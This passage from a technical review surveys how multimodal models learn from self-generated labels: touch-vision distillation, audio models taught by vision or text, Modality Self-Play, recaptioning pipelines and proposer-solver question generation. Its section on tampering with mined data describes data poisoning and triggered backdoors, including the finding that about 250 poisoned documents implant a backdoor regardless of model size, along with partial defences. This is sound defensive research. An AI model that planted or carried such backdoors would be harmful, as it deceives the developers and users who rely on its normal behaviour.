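| Force (estimated labels) | 0.100 | 0.381 | R² |

The vision-only predictor for mass was worse than guessing the average, so part of the large gain reflects a weak baseline. With a stronger image encoder and a logarithmic mass scale, the gain was 0.263. For density, vision-only accuracy was at chance, and touch raised it by less than seven points. On real recordings, touch improved hardness classification by 11.7 points. In a simulated picking task, the success rate rose from 24.6% to 97.9% when the robot received touch as well as vision. Making the vision-only network eight times wider and doubling its training closed only 4.5% of that gap.

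Generated touch recordings could still be useful when a laboratory changes its hardware. Tu and colleagues trained a classifier of robot grasps on recordings from DIGIT and tested it on GelSight, another camera-based touch sensor. Adding generated GelSight recordings to the training data raised the classifier's accuracy on GelSight from 50.0% to 99.4%. However, the generator had learned from real GelSight recordings in the public datasets, so this doesn't show that it could imitate a sensor with no existing recordings.

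### When the stronger sense teaches the weaker

For some sounds, an audio model gives more accurate labels than a vision model. *Bridging Ears and Eyes* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared an audio model, Qwen2-Audio, with a vision model, Qwen2-VL, on ten-second videos from the VGGSound collection. The audio model received only the soundtrack and the vision model received only the silent video. Each chose the source of the sound from ten options. The vision model was more accurate in 226 of 286 classes of sound, but the audio model was better at recognising coughing, sneezing and whistling, which are easy to hear and hard to see. People who took the same test with only sound or only video showed much the same pattern.

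This suggested a way to choose the teacher for each clip. Jiang and colleagues trained a small classifier, which they call a switch, to predict from the sound whether a clip belonged to a class in which vision was stronger. If so, the audio model trained on the vision model's answer. Otherwise, it trained on its own answer, which helped it keep what it already knew.

The audio model's accuracy on the test set rose from 69.0% to 89.4%, well above the 80.8% of its teacher. Training on the correct labels instead gave 92.8%, so the vision model's labels were enough for most of that gain. One explanation for the student overtaking its teacher is that many of the teacher's errors average out. As in the mug example, a badly framed video can mislead the vision model but sounds no different from a well-framed one. The audio model may also have improved by practising the format of the test. Its accuracy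 on an unrelated collection of sounds rose too, from 60.0% to 72.3%.

With the roles reversed, the vision model improved from 80.8% to 83.9%. The gain was smaller because the audio model was the stronger teacher in far fewer classes.

The method needs no correct labels for the 149,460 training clips, but it needs a separate set of labelled clips to build the switch. Jiang and colleagues used 14,300 of these to find out which sense was better in each class. They did not report results from training on the vision model's answer for every clip, so it is hard to say how much the switch contributed. All the videos also came from a collection in which the source of the sound is usually visible, which gives a visual teacher an advantage.

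A touch laboratory would face this problem at the start, because it can't know where vision is unreliable without some labels from people or instruments, and its touch model would still be too weak to take over as the teacher.

### Teaching audio with a language model's own answers

The teacher can also be text. In *Alignment Is All You Need*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) built an audio-language model by training only the projector and keeping the audio encoder and language model frozen. Their training data came from captioned recordings, but they didn't train the model to repeat the captions.

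Suppose a recording has the caption "a dog barks while rain falls". The language model reads the caption, without any instruction, and writes whatever response it would naturally give, perhaps a remark about a dog outside in bad weather. The projector then trains on the recording until the same language model produces the same response from the sound. If x is the recording, E the encoder, P the projector and r the response, training minimizes

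−Σₜ log p(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, P(E(x))).

The language model already gives r a high probability when it reads the caption, so the projector only has to make the sound have the same effect as the caption. This works less well if another language model writes the responses. With a projector attached to Qwen3, average accuracy on MMAU, a test of questions about sound, music and speech, was 60.6% when Qwen3 wrote the responses and 54.7% when Qwen2.5 wrote them. In a loop that also changes the language model, the old responses might therefore suit the model less well after each round, and the laboratory would have to generate new ones.

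The two main versions trained on about 577,000 recordings. The better one on environmental sounds scored 80.8% in that part of MMAU, slightly above the 79.6% of Audio Flamingo 3, which trained on 46 times as many samples. On the full MMAU test, it scored lower than Audio Flamingo 3, 66.3% against 72.4%. Both versions followed instructions better than the other open audio models in the comparison, which makes sense because training had not altered the language model.

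Zhou and colleagues argue that if a model responds identically to a sound and its caption without an instruction, it will also do so under any instruction. This could hold only if the match were exact, even for responses the model would almost never give. Training on a limited set of typical responses only approximates that match, so the model may respond differently to the sound and the caption when asked about a detail missing from those responses.

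Speech was the weak point because the captions, and therefore the responses written from them, contained too little about what people said and how they said it. Extra training on questions about speech raised the speech score by 5.1 points but lowered the scores for sound and music by 4.8 and 4.2. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem either. When the training set grew from 400,000 to 4 million recordings, MMAU scores stayed flat for all four encoders tested, although scores on a test with more complex reasoning rose for three of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the flat scores to the frozen encoder, because a projector can't recover details that the encoder has discarded.

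### Modality Self-Play

These methods improve a model's understanding of one new signal. Some questions require two signals at once, such as which instrument in a video is playing the melody. Models usually learn to answer these from video with its soundtrack. *MSP* (Moseley, Reza and colleagues, October 2026) describes Modality Self-Play, a method that never trains on a picture and a sound from the same recording. When one of the two is missing, the model writes a sentence to stand in for it.

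The system uses two frozen encoders, MetaCLIP for images and LAION-CLAP for sound. Each was trained contrastively alongside a text encoder, so a caption and the picture or sound it describes have related embeddings. A projector turns each 512-number embedding into a single token for the language model, Qwen3-8B.

In phase 1, the projectors train on captioned images and captioned sounds, one modality at a time. The language model is frozen for the first 2,000 steps, and then low-rank adapters in it train too.

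The phase 1 model then writes the stand-ins. Given a picture, it writes one short sentence about what the scene would sound like. For a photograph of someone leading a horse around a sandy ring, it wrote "A horse is neighing and hooves are clopping on the ground." Given a sound, it writes a caption for an imagined photograph. The prompts include examples in the style of the captions each encoder was trained on, and they ban words from the wrong sense, such as "picture" in a description of a sound.

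The matching text encoder turns this sentence into 512 numbers, and the projector for the missing modality turns those into a token, just as it would for a real picture or sound. The language model receives this token instead of the text. Text embeddings and sound embeddings lie in somewhat different regions even when their meanings match, and the projector has trained only on embeddings of real sounds. A linear map called the bridge corrects the offset between the two regions.

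To fit the bridge for sound, Moseley and colleagues took 500 captioned sounds, put the caption embeddings in the rows of a matrix T, and put the embeddings of the matching sounds in the rows of a matrix R. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimizes ‖TW − R‖² + λ‖W‖², and the solution is

W = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹TᵀR, with λ = 1.

The bridge maps a new text embedding t to Wᵀt. The term λ discourages large weights. It is needed because 500 examples are too few to determine a map between 512-dimensional spaces, so TᵀT would have no inverse without it. On another 500 pairs, the bridge for sound reduced the average distance between the text embeddings and their targets from 0.94 to 0.70. A second bridge, for images, reduced it from 8.22 to 0.86. Both bridges then stay fixed.

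Phase 2 trains the projectors and adapters on questions and answers. Each example has one real input and one stand-in, such as a real photograph with an imagined sound. If a training video has both pictures and sound, the system uses one and discards the other. In the final tests, the model receives real pictures and real sound together for the first time.

Two of the tests were AVQA, which covers everyday videos, and MUSIC-AVQA, which covers musical performances. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions with both picture and sound.

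| Training | AVQA | MUSIC-AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 only | 70.21 | 45.75 |
| Questions and answers, no stand-ins | 77.46 | 55.18 |
| Questions and answers, stand-ins, no bridge | 82.91 | 58.60 |
| Questions and answers, stand-ins and bridge | 85.58 | 65.65 |

The stand-ins added 5.45 points on AVQA and 3.42 on MUSIC-AVQA, measured from the second row to the third. The bridge then added 2.67 and 7.05 points, respectively. Moseley and colleagues credit the stand-ins with nearly 13 points on each test, but they compare the third row with the first, so their figure includes the benefit of practising questions.

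The model writes each stand-in from the real input, so the stand-in adds no information about the answer. The stand-ins probably help by giving the model practice at handling a picture token and a sound token in the same prompt. This would also explain why they don't have to be accurate. From the sound of an engine and tyres, for example, the model wrote "A silver car speeds down a curvy mountain road at sunrise," but the video showed a white double-decker bus on a motorway. Moseley and colleagues argue that a stand-in only has to be consistent with the real input. They did not train a model on deliberately bad stand-ins, so nobody knows how wrong the sentences can be before they do harm.

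Imagined inputs are much less useful when the model has to answer questions about a real video. With real sound and pictures, it scored 85.58% on AVQA and 65.65% on MUSIC-AVQA. Replacing only the sound with an imagined one reduced these scores to 81.19% and 57.34%, and replacing only the picture reduced them to 79.28% and 62.87%. With both imagined, they fell to 75.75% and 41.33%, and the MUSIC-AVQA score was lower than after phase 1. Sound from the wrong video also hurt performance more than a neutral placeholder did, which is evidence that the model uses the sound.

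The high AVQA score with two imagined inputs suggests that many of its questions are easy to answer by guessing from the general scene. A smaller experiment by Moseley and colleagues supports this. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on AVQA with different kinds of data. It scored 87.45% with real pairs of pictures and sound, 86.00% with stand-ins, 81.46% when training alternated between pictures and sound with the other slot empty, and 80.72% with pictures alone. Sound therefore had little room to improve the score, and the small gap between stand-ins and real pairs may not hold on harder tests. On OmniBench, which also combines pictures, sound and text, the best version of MSP scored 43.26%, compared with 56.13% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a 2025 model trained on paired recordings.

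MSP removes the need for only one kind of paired data. It still requires captioned images, captioned sounds, encoders that other groups have trained on large captioned collections, and the pairs used to fit and check the bridges. To apply it to touch, the laboratory would need a touch encoder that shares a space with a text encoder. Fu and colleagues trained a candidate, but it learned most of its vocabulary from GPT-4V's labels, which often use the word "cool".

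Modality Self-Play also runs for only one round, despite its name. The phase 1 model writes the stand-ins, and phase 2 trains on those stored sentences. Moseley and colleagues did not try a second round, in which the phase 2 model would write new stand-ins and train on them.

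## Mining raw media and rewriting its captions

The touch laboratory made its own pairs by photographing every press. For common modalities, a laboratory can instead find pairs in web pages, videos and archives, which already contain billions of recordings with some text or sound attached. Much of this material is poorly matched. A shop may show a jumper next to the words "free returns", and a travel blog may caption a photograph of a lake with a joke. A laboratory can search for the usable pairs (mining) or have a model write better captions (recaptioning). Most large projects do both.

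### From raw media to pairs

The first task is to find places where two modalities record the same thing. On a web page, a program collects each image with its alt-text, the short description that page authors attach for people who can't see the image. In a video, the pictures and soundtrack are synchronized, so any few seconds form a pair, but the sound may be music that an editor added later. A program can keep only the clips whose frames and sound have similar embeddings. Sensor archives need matching timestamps and a rule for finding the relevant moments. For the touch dataset that GPT-4V labelled, for example, software detected contact.

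Next, the program removes duplicates. Otherwise, a popular product photograph could appear thousands of times, and images from the final test could end up in the training data. The program can find exact copies by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from every byte of a file, and resized or cropped copies by looking for nearly identical embeddings.

The program then scores how well each text fits its image, usually with CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained contrastively on 400 million captioned images. The score is the cosine similarity between the image embedding u and the text embedding v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The laboratory keeps the pairs that score above some threshold.

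According to *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024), the makers of the public dataset DataComp-1B started with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs and kept only about 1.3 billion after safety checks, removal of duplicates, CLIP scoring and a filter on the images themselves. Li and colleagues still found many of the remaining captions poor.

### Turning speech into text

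Speech recognition makes it possible to mine recordings that nobody has transcribed. A specialist model transcribes the speech, and a different model then trains on the transcripts.

The best-known case involves Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.* (New York Times, 2024) reported that by late 2021 OpenAI had exhausted the reputable English text on the internet, and that its researchers created Whisper, which could transcribe YouTube videos. Some employees discussed whether this might break YouTube's rules, according to three people with knowledge of the conversations. The Verge summarized the investigation in *OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4*. Google transcribed YouTube videos for training text too, according to the NZ Herald's version of the story, which also relied on unnamed sources.

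A transcript records only the words, not the speaker's tone or a dog barking outside. It may still help a model learn a new modality. For example, a baker who says on camera that the dough should feel tacky provides touch vocabulary that photo captions rarely contain, although the video has no touch recording. The baker may say this before the dough comes into view, so a program that matches sentences to frames by time alone will produce some mismatched pairs.

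### BLIP's captioner and filter

Later recaptioning methods build on *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022). The team, at Salesforce, trained a vision-language model on 14 million images, mostly from the web, and made two copies of it. They then tuned each copy separately on COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, training one to write captions (the captioner) and the other to judge whether a text matched an image (the filter).

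The captioner wrote a new caption for every web image. For a photograph that its owner had captioned "from bridge near my house", it wrote "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". The filter then checked the new caption and the original web text against the image, and removed any text that didn't match. A new model trained on the remaining pairs and the human-written captions.

Li and colleagues tested how often the new model ranked a correct caption first for a COCO image. It did so 78.4% of the time after training on the original web text. Using only the captioner or only the filter raised this to 79.1–79.7%, and using both raised it to 80.6%. Training for longer on the web text gave no improvement, so the gain came from the better captions.

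The captioner could search for the most probable caption or pick at random among likely words. The model learned more from the random captions, which were more varied, even though the filter rejected 25% of them and 19% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that the most probable captions are safe and common, and so contain little that is new.

BLIP's labels came from a tuned copy of the same kind of model that later trained on them. The tuning required human captions, which *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) raises as a limitation. It also suggests that the method works best when clean data from the target domain is available. For touch, this would mean recordings that people had already described.

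### Why a second filter may add nothing

Suppose 400 of 1,000 mined pairs are good, and a filter keeps 90% of the good pairs and 20% of the bad ones. It keeps 360 good pairs and 120 bad ones, so 75% of the 480 remaining pairs are good.

If a second filter has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first filter's, it keeps 324 of the 360 good pairs and 24 of the 120 bad ones, raising the share of good pairs from 75% to 93%. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it keeps all 480 pairs and the share stays at 75%.

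If each independent filter keeps a fraction t of the good pairs and a fraction f of the bad ones, it multiplies the ratio of good to bad pairs by t/f. Here t/f is 4.5, so the ratio rises from 0.67 to 3 after the first filter and to 13.5 after the second. Real filters usually fall between the two extremes. For example, if the second filter kept 95% of the 360 good pairs and 60% of the 120 bad pairs that passed the first, 83% of the remaining pairs would be good.

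BLIP tests this directly. When the captioner and the filter shared most of their weights, the filter rejected only 8% of the captions instead of 25%, and the new model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to confirmation bias, because a filter that shares weights with the captioner is less likely to reject its mistakes. A touch laboratory would therefore gain more from checking labels against a force reading than from having its vision model check its own labels.

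### VILA²: four rounds of recaptioning

The BLIP team proposed repeating their procedure over several rounds. In *VILA²*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran such a loop without BLIP's filter. They trained a vision-language model, VILA₀, on images with their web text. VILA₀ wrote long captions for the images, which the researchers added to the original text. They trained a new model, VILA₁, from scratch on the images and combined text, and VILA₁ wrote the captions used to train VILA₂.

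The test of successive rounds used 5% of the training data. In each round, the latest model wrote new captions for half of the sampled images from COYO, a collection of captioned web images. The table shows the average length of the original COYO text and of each round's new captions, with scores on four benchmarks. VQAv2 has general questions about photographs, TextVQA has questions about text in images, and ScienceQA and MMMU have school and university questions. The last column gives the simple average of all eight benchmarks Fang and colleagues used.

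| Model | Words per caption | VQAv2 | TextVQA | ScienceQA | MMMU | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA₀ | 11.9 | 79.6 | 61.6 | 68.4 | 33.8 | 61.6 |
| VILA₁ | 101.2 | 80.0 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VILA₂ | 117.1 | 80.8 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 35.2 | 63.2 |
| VILA₃ | 126.8 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 35.5 | 63.4 |
| VILA₄ | 125.9 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 71.2 | 35.0 | 63.3 |

The average score rose for three rounds, as Fang and colleagues conclude, but the first round produced more than three quarters of the total gain, and the later differences are small enough that some may be chance. Training VILA₀ for one or two more passes over the original data barely changed its scores, so the improvement did not come from extra computation.

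Human judgments followed a similar pattern. Eleven evaluators compared captions for 200 images and chose the ones with fewer hallucinations (details not in the image). They preferred captions from later rounds to the original text 71.6% of the time and to first-round captions 54.6% of the time. They had no clear preference between third-round captions and later ones.

In one example, the web text for a photograph was "Boris Johnson riding on the street." The first-round caption described a man in a blue suit and mentioned a nonexistent basket on his bicycle. The second described a grey jacket and gave the wrong text for a sign, and the third described a black jacket. None of the three gave his name, the one fact the web text contributed. Such omissions may be why keeping the original text helped. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports absent objects, training on the new captions alone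 lowered the score from 84.2 to 81.0, while training on both texts raised it to 85.0.

When the gains stopped, Fang and colleagues added new information. They tuned a copy of the model on a million conversations about where objects are, which they had generated from 3D datasets, and used this specialist to rewrite the captions. The next model averaged 64.0 on the eight benchmarks, although its scores on two of them, GQA and LLaVA-Bench, fell. The team also built specialists in reading text and in locating objects.

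VILA² is the clearest case here of a model that labels its own training data, but it also trained on ShareGPT4V, a set of captions derived from GPT-4V. The method is attractive for its low cost, which Fang and colleagues put at $0.12 per thousand images, compared with $36 for human labelling.

### When another model writes the captions

A laboratory can also take its captions from a separate model that is not part of the loop. Li, Tu and colleagues built a captioner from Llama 3 and the vision-language design LLaVA, and used it to recaption all 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B. They called the result Recap-DataComp-1B and trained CLIP models and image generators on it. The captioner was much larger than the CLIP models that learned from it, and they ran the process only once.

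The new captions were about five times as long as the web text. But training a CLIP model on them alone lowered its accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs from 69.7% to 36.0%, probably because the new captions describe things without naming them. For example, the web text for one image was "Western Kingbird", while the new caption described a small grey and yellow bird with a black beak.

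Mixing the web text with the new captions solved most of the problem. Using the web text 80% of the time and the new caption otherwise gave 69.2% accuracy on ImageNet and raised accuracy at finding the right COCO image for a caption from 37.7% to 42.2%. Joining both texts into one, which had worked for VILA², gave only 43.3% on ImageNet.

Many of the new captions were also wrong. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent team had GPT-4o check 1,000 of them detail by detail, and only 29.7% had no hallucinated detail. The team therefore built a specialist captioner with the help of stronger models. GPT-4o drafted captions from both the images and their web text, to preserve names. The team then used the 43,408 captions that remained after human review to tune Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language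 model.

This tuned model then wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images. Two critics, each with 72 billion parameters, split the captions into details and checked each detail against the image. The best and worst captions formed a pair for direct preference optimization. Long captions contain more chances for error, so the model might have learned only to write less. To prevent this, the team balanced the lengths of the better and worse captions. When progress stalled, the improved model wrote new captions, and the team repeated the process once.

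The share of captions without hallucinations rose from 48.3% for the original Qwen2-VL-7B to 77.9%. In the finished dataset of 100 million images, 4.2% of details were still wrong. Because each caption had about eight details, more than a fifth of the captions contained a mistake.

The captions then trained a different vision-language model, with 20 million images for each type of caption. Its average score over 15 measures was:

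| Training captions | Average score | Model's own captions without hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 53.1 | 68.4% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 52.1 | 33.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untuned | 58.3 | 65.1% |
| Tencent's specialist | 59.4 | 73.9% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the gain of 6.2 points over web text, but the untuned captioner alone provided 5.2 of those points. The work on reducing hallucinations mainly made the trained model more truthful. The comparison with Recap-DataComp-1B is less exact because it used different images.

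### SIcog and OURO: labelling with a small amount of help

SIcog, the method in *Will Pre-Training Ever End?* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), also has a model label its own data, but trains it briefly first. The model trained on step-by-step descriptions of 35,000 images, written by GPT-4o, and on 35,000 examples of visual reasoning. It then wrote several captions for each of 118,000 unlabelled images.

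The filter compares the attempts with one another. For N candidate captions, it selects the caption c with the highest average similarity to the others,

(1/N) Σⱼ sim(c, cⱼ),

and skips the image if this average is below a threshold τ. As with the agreement filter in the touch example, a mistake that the model repeats every time will pass. The formula also favours the most typical caption, so it may remove the unusual details from which BLIP's model seemed to learn most.

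The self-written captions worked about as well as captions from Qwen2-VL-72B, a model about ten times as large. In the high-resolution version, training on the self-written captions gave 51.6% on MMStar, a broad test of image understanding, compared with 51.9% for the larger model's captions. The self-written captions were better for questions about documents and worse for ScienceQA. Adding self-written answers and text-only data raised the MMStar score to 52.5%, from 48.9% for the starting model. But when the same recipe started from a weaker model based on Llama 3.1, the MMStar score fell slightly.

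Zhang and colleagues also ran a second round with 148,000 more images. It added 1.5 points on one benchmark but lowered scores on some others. They think the drops may be due to too many captions relative to other data. Results from SIcog and VILA² suggest that a second round usually adds much less than the first.

In *OURO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2-VL-7B label its own data in finer detail. Separate tools for finding objects and reading text divided each image into regions, then subdivided those. The model described every region, a program merged the descriptions, and the model wrote questions and answers from them. It then trained on this material. Xu and colleagues call the procedure recursive because it works through smaller and smaller regions, but report only one pass of labelling and training.

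Most scores improved. Accuracy on OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, rose from 57.9% to 66.2%. ScienceQA accuracy fell from 95.4% to 87.0%, even though Xu and colleagues built part of the training material from that dataset. The results also leave doubt about how much the self-made labels contributed. With five image regions per example, their preferred setting, training on the original human annotations gave the same OKVQA score. Across six benchmarks, the model's labels were better by only 0.6 points on average, and on one benchmark they were 5.7 points worse. With three regions, the advantage of the model's labels was much larger.

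### Good examples that filters discard

A filter that keeps 90% of the good pairs may still discard most of the rare cases. Suppose that 40 of the 400 good pairs in the earlier calculation show rare cases, such as a fingertip slipping on wet glass, and the filter keeps 352 of the 360 common cases but only 8 of the 40 rare ones. It has kept 90% overall, but rare cases have fallen from one in ten good pairs to one in 45. If the model trained on the remaining pairs becomes the next filter, it has even less chance to learn to recognize slipping by touch. This is one route to model collapse, the loss of variety over repeated rounds.

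This risk is greatest for a new modality, because the scoring model has had little training on it. Even a change in writing style can distort a score. Li and colleagues used CLIP to compare the web text in DataComp-1B with their longer captions, on a scale where the two scores add up to 100. Standard CLIP, trained on short captions, rated them almost equally, at 50.4 for the web text and 49.6 for the new captions. LongCLIP, a version tuned on long captions, gave the new ones 89.9. A standard CLIP filter would have missed most of the improvement that LongCLIP detected. But the Tencent team found hallucinations in most of the new captions, so a high LongCLIP score does not guarantee that the details are right.

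Recaptioning can make some of the rejected images usable. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) keeps the web text for images with high CLIP scores. It uses BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, to write new captions for the others and returns those images to the training pool. This mixture gave the best results at the medium scale tested, though the new captions also needed filtering.

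Rewriting captions helps only if the captioner understands the image, so it would not help with recordings of slipping fingertips. For those, the laboratory could have people inspect a random sample of what the filter rejected, or lower the filter's threshold for unusual recordings. For SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images, researchers went further and mined the cases where the model failed.

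### Tampering with mined data

Anyone can publish on the web, so mined data may include material planted to change how a model behaves. This is called data poisoning. One form aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues concluded that outsiders could feasibly tamper with web-scale training data.

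Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples regardless of the training set's size. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, 0.1% in one earlier study, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 text models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tested a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish.

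Adding 250 poisoned documents created the backdoor at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. A hundred documents were not enough. In smaller experiments with other behaviours, including some during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data. A laboratory therefore can't rely on a larger dataset to make poisoned examples harmless. The experiments used only text, so the figure of 250 may not apply to captioned images or touch recordings.

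The available defences offer only partial protection. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, but slowly and by varying amounts, and Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences. A laboratory can mine only sources it trusts and record where each example came from, so that it can remove a suspect source and retrain. It can also store a file's checksum at the first inspection and reject the file if its contents later change. These measures don't detect material that was already harmful when first inspected. A filter like CLIP, built to find mismatched captions, may pass a planted example that looks ordinary.

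Recaptioning discards text that outsiders wrote but keeps their images, and the methods that worked best kept the web text too. The touch laboratory is less exposed to tampering because its recordings come from its own robot. However, its vision model learned from the web, and if somebody had tampered with that model, its labels could pass the damage on.

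## Training on questions and answers the model writes itself

Training on captions teaches a model to describe its input but gives it little practice at reasoning, such as working out from a chart which month had twice as much rain as March. Such practice requires questions with answers, which are slow and expensive for people to write. Several recent methods have the model write the questions itself from images with no text attached. They adapt a procedure that R-Zero and other text-only systems used in 2025.

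### A proposer and a solver

One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a question about a given image, and another copy, the solver, answers it. The two copies start out identical, and training then adjusts each for its own task. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training procedure and tests it on open vision-language models with seven and eight billion parameters.

Suppose the image is a bar chart of monthly rainfall, and the proposer writes "How many months had more than 50 mm of rain?" The solver answers ten times, picking its words partly at random so that the attempts can differ. Six attempts end in "4", three in "5" and one in "3". The most common answer, 4, becomes the pseudo-label, and its share of the attempts is the self-consistency score. For an image x, a question q and M answers y₁ to y_M, the score is

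c(x, q) = (1/M) maxₐ Σⱼ 1[yⱼ = a],

where 1[yⱼ = a] equals 1 if attempt j gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The rainfall question has a score of 0.6.

RISE keeps a question only if c, the share of the solver's ten attempts that give the most common answer, is between 0.3 and 0.8. When nine or ten attempts agree, the solver has little left to learn from the question, and when fewer than three agree, the pseudo-label is mostly noise. The lower limit is lenient, since it admits pseudo-labels that differ from seven of the ten answers.

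The proposer earns a difficulty reward of min(c, 1 − c). The reward peaks at 0.5 when half of the attempts agree, so the proposer learns to write questions that the solver can only sometimes answer consistently. The rainfall question earns the proposer 0.4, and a question that always gets the same answer earns it nothing. The solver earns 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. Both roles lose a point for output in the wrong format.

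### Turning rewards into training

Most of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train on the rewards. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of responses and compares each response's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

The result is called the advantage. If the solver answers the rainfall question five more times and three answers match the pseudo-label, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each matching response then has an advantage of 0.82, and each of the others has −1.22. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, with a limit on the size of each update.

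Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network to estimate the reward a response should earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it does not need this network. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. This is another reason to drop questions that the solver always answers the same way.

The proposer and solver train alternately. While the proposer trains, the solver's weights stay fixed and its answers are used to compute the proposer's reward. The solver then trains on questions from the updated proposer, and the cycle repeats.

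### VisPlay, EvoLMM, V-Zero and RISE

VisPlay (2025) brought this procedure from text to images. It rewards the proposer for varied questions as well as difficult ones, and trains each role for a long stretch before switching to the other.

EvoLMM (2025) uses a continuous reward for agreement instead of an all-or-nothing match. In a simple version, the reward for each answer is the share of attempts that gave it, so in the rainfall example "4" would get 0.6 and "5" would get 0.3. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, tried this simple version on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. It added only 0.2 points on average over two visual mathematics tests, while a majority vote added 1.8. They list EvoLMM itself at 35.2% on a set of five such tests, compared with 34.6% for the untrained model. A graded reward avoids giving all the credit to one answer, but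 it also rewards wrong answers, which may be why the gains are so small.

*V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the proposer is rewarded. The proposer writes a multiple-choice question together with a quick guess at the answer. The solver then reasons through the question ten times, and the most common answer is compared with the guess. If they match, the reward is the usual min(c, 1 − c), where c is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. If they differ, the reward is 0.5c. For example, when nine of ten attempts agree, the reward is 0.1 if the guess matches their answer and 0.45 if it doesn't. The rule therefore favours questions that look easy but need careful thought. However, it assumes that the reasoning corrected the guess, and the reward is just as high when those nine attempts reach the same wrong answer.

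V-Zero trained on about 9,000 images, mostly geometry diagrams. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on six tests from 49.9% to 51.2% after one round and 51.9% after two. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO on human-written questions and answers for the same images, and it reached 50.8%. More than half of V-Zero's lead came from a single test, MMMU, so this is weak evidence that self-written questions are better than human ones, but it does suggest that they can be about as useful. A three-billion-parameter model gained much less, rising from 43.2% to 43.9% and then slipping to 43.8%.

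RISE switches the roles every 5 training steps instead of every 20, so the proposer always trains against a fairly recent solver. It also adds a supervisor, which is the current solver with a different prompt. The supervisor checks that a question makes sense, that the image contains the answer and that the question tests the skill the proposer named. It also checks the pseudo-label before the solver trains.

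The third change addresses the proposer's tendency to write more and more questions about counting and mathematics, which earn high difficulty rewards easily. RISE sorts questions into six skills and pays a bonus for rare ones. If nₖ is the recent number of questions on skill k and n̄ is the average over all six, the bonus is

b(k) = max((n̄ − nₖ)/n̄, 0).

When skills average 40 questions each and logical reasoning has only 10, a new logic question gets a rarity bonus of 0.75. The reward is the difficulty score, plus 0.2 if the supervisor accepts the question, plus 0.2 times the bonus, so the bonus adds 0.15 to the logic question's reward.

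Each training step used 256 unlabelled images from a pool of about 47,000. Over 60 steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on seven tests rose from 48.2% to 52.3%, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 53.4% to 57.4%. The older model made three quarters of its gain in the first 20 steps, while the newer one improved more steadily.

The supervisor mattered most in RISE. With short turns but no supervisor or skill bonus, the older model reached 50.4% after 20 steps, then fell to 44.9% by step 60, below its starting score, as the proposer wrote more faulty questions. Adding the supervisor raised the final score to 51.7%, and also adding the skill bonus raised it to 52.3%. BLIP's filter missed many of the captioner's mistakes when the two shared weights. RISE's supervisor shares weights with the solver but not with the proposer, which may be why it still catches bad questions. It is less well placed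 to judge the solver's own majority answer.

The table gives the gains of all four methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points. The three tests after MMMU cover visual mathematics. The V-Zero figures are from Wang and colleagues. The rest are from Xu and colleagues, who reran VisPlay and took EvoLMM's results from the EvoLMM paper.

| Method | Main change | MMMU | MathVerse | MathVision | MathVista |
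|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | Applies the text procedure to images | +3.4 | +2.6 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| EvoLMM | Continuous reward for agreement | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| V-Zero | Rewards questions on which guess and vote differ | +3.9 | +3.0 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| RISE | Short turns, supervisor, skill bonus | +5.6 | +4.5 | +5.1 | +2.4 |

RISE has the largest gain in every column, but the papers report different scores for the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The RISE paper reports 49.7% on MMMU and 58.7% on MathVista, while the V-Zero paper reports 54.7% and 68.2%. After training, the RISE model reached 55.3% on MMMU, barely above V-Zero's starting score, and 61.1% on MathVista, well below it. Differences in prompts and grading can therefore outweigh the gains from training, so the table doesn't show which method is best.

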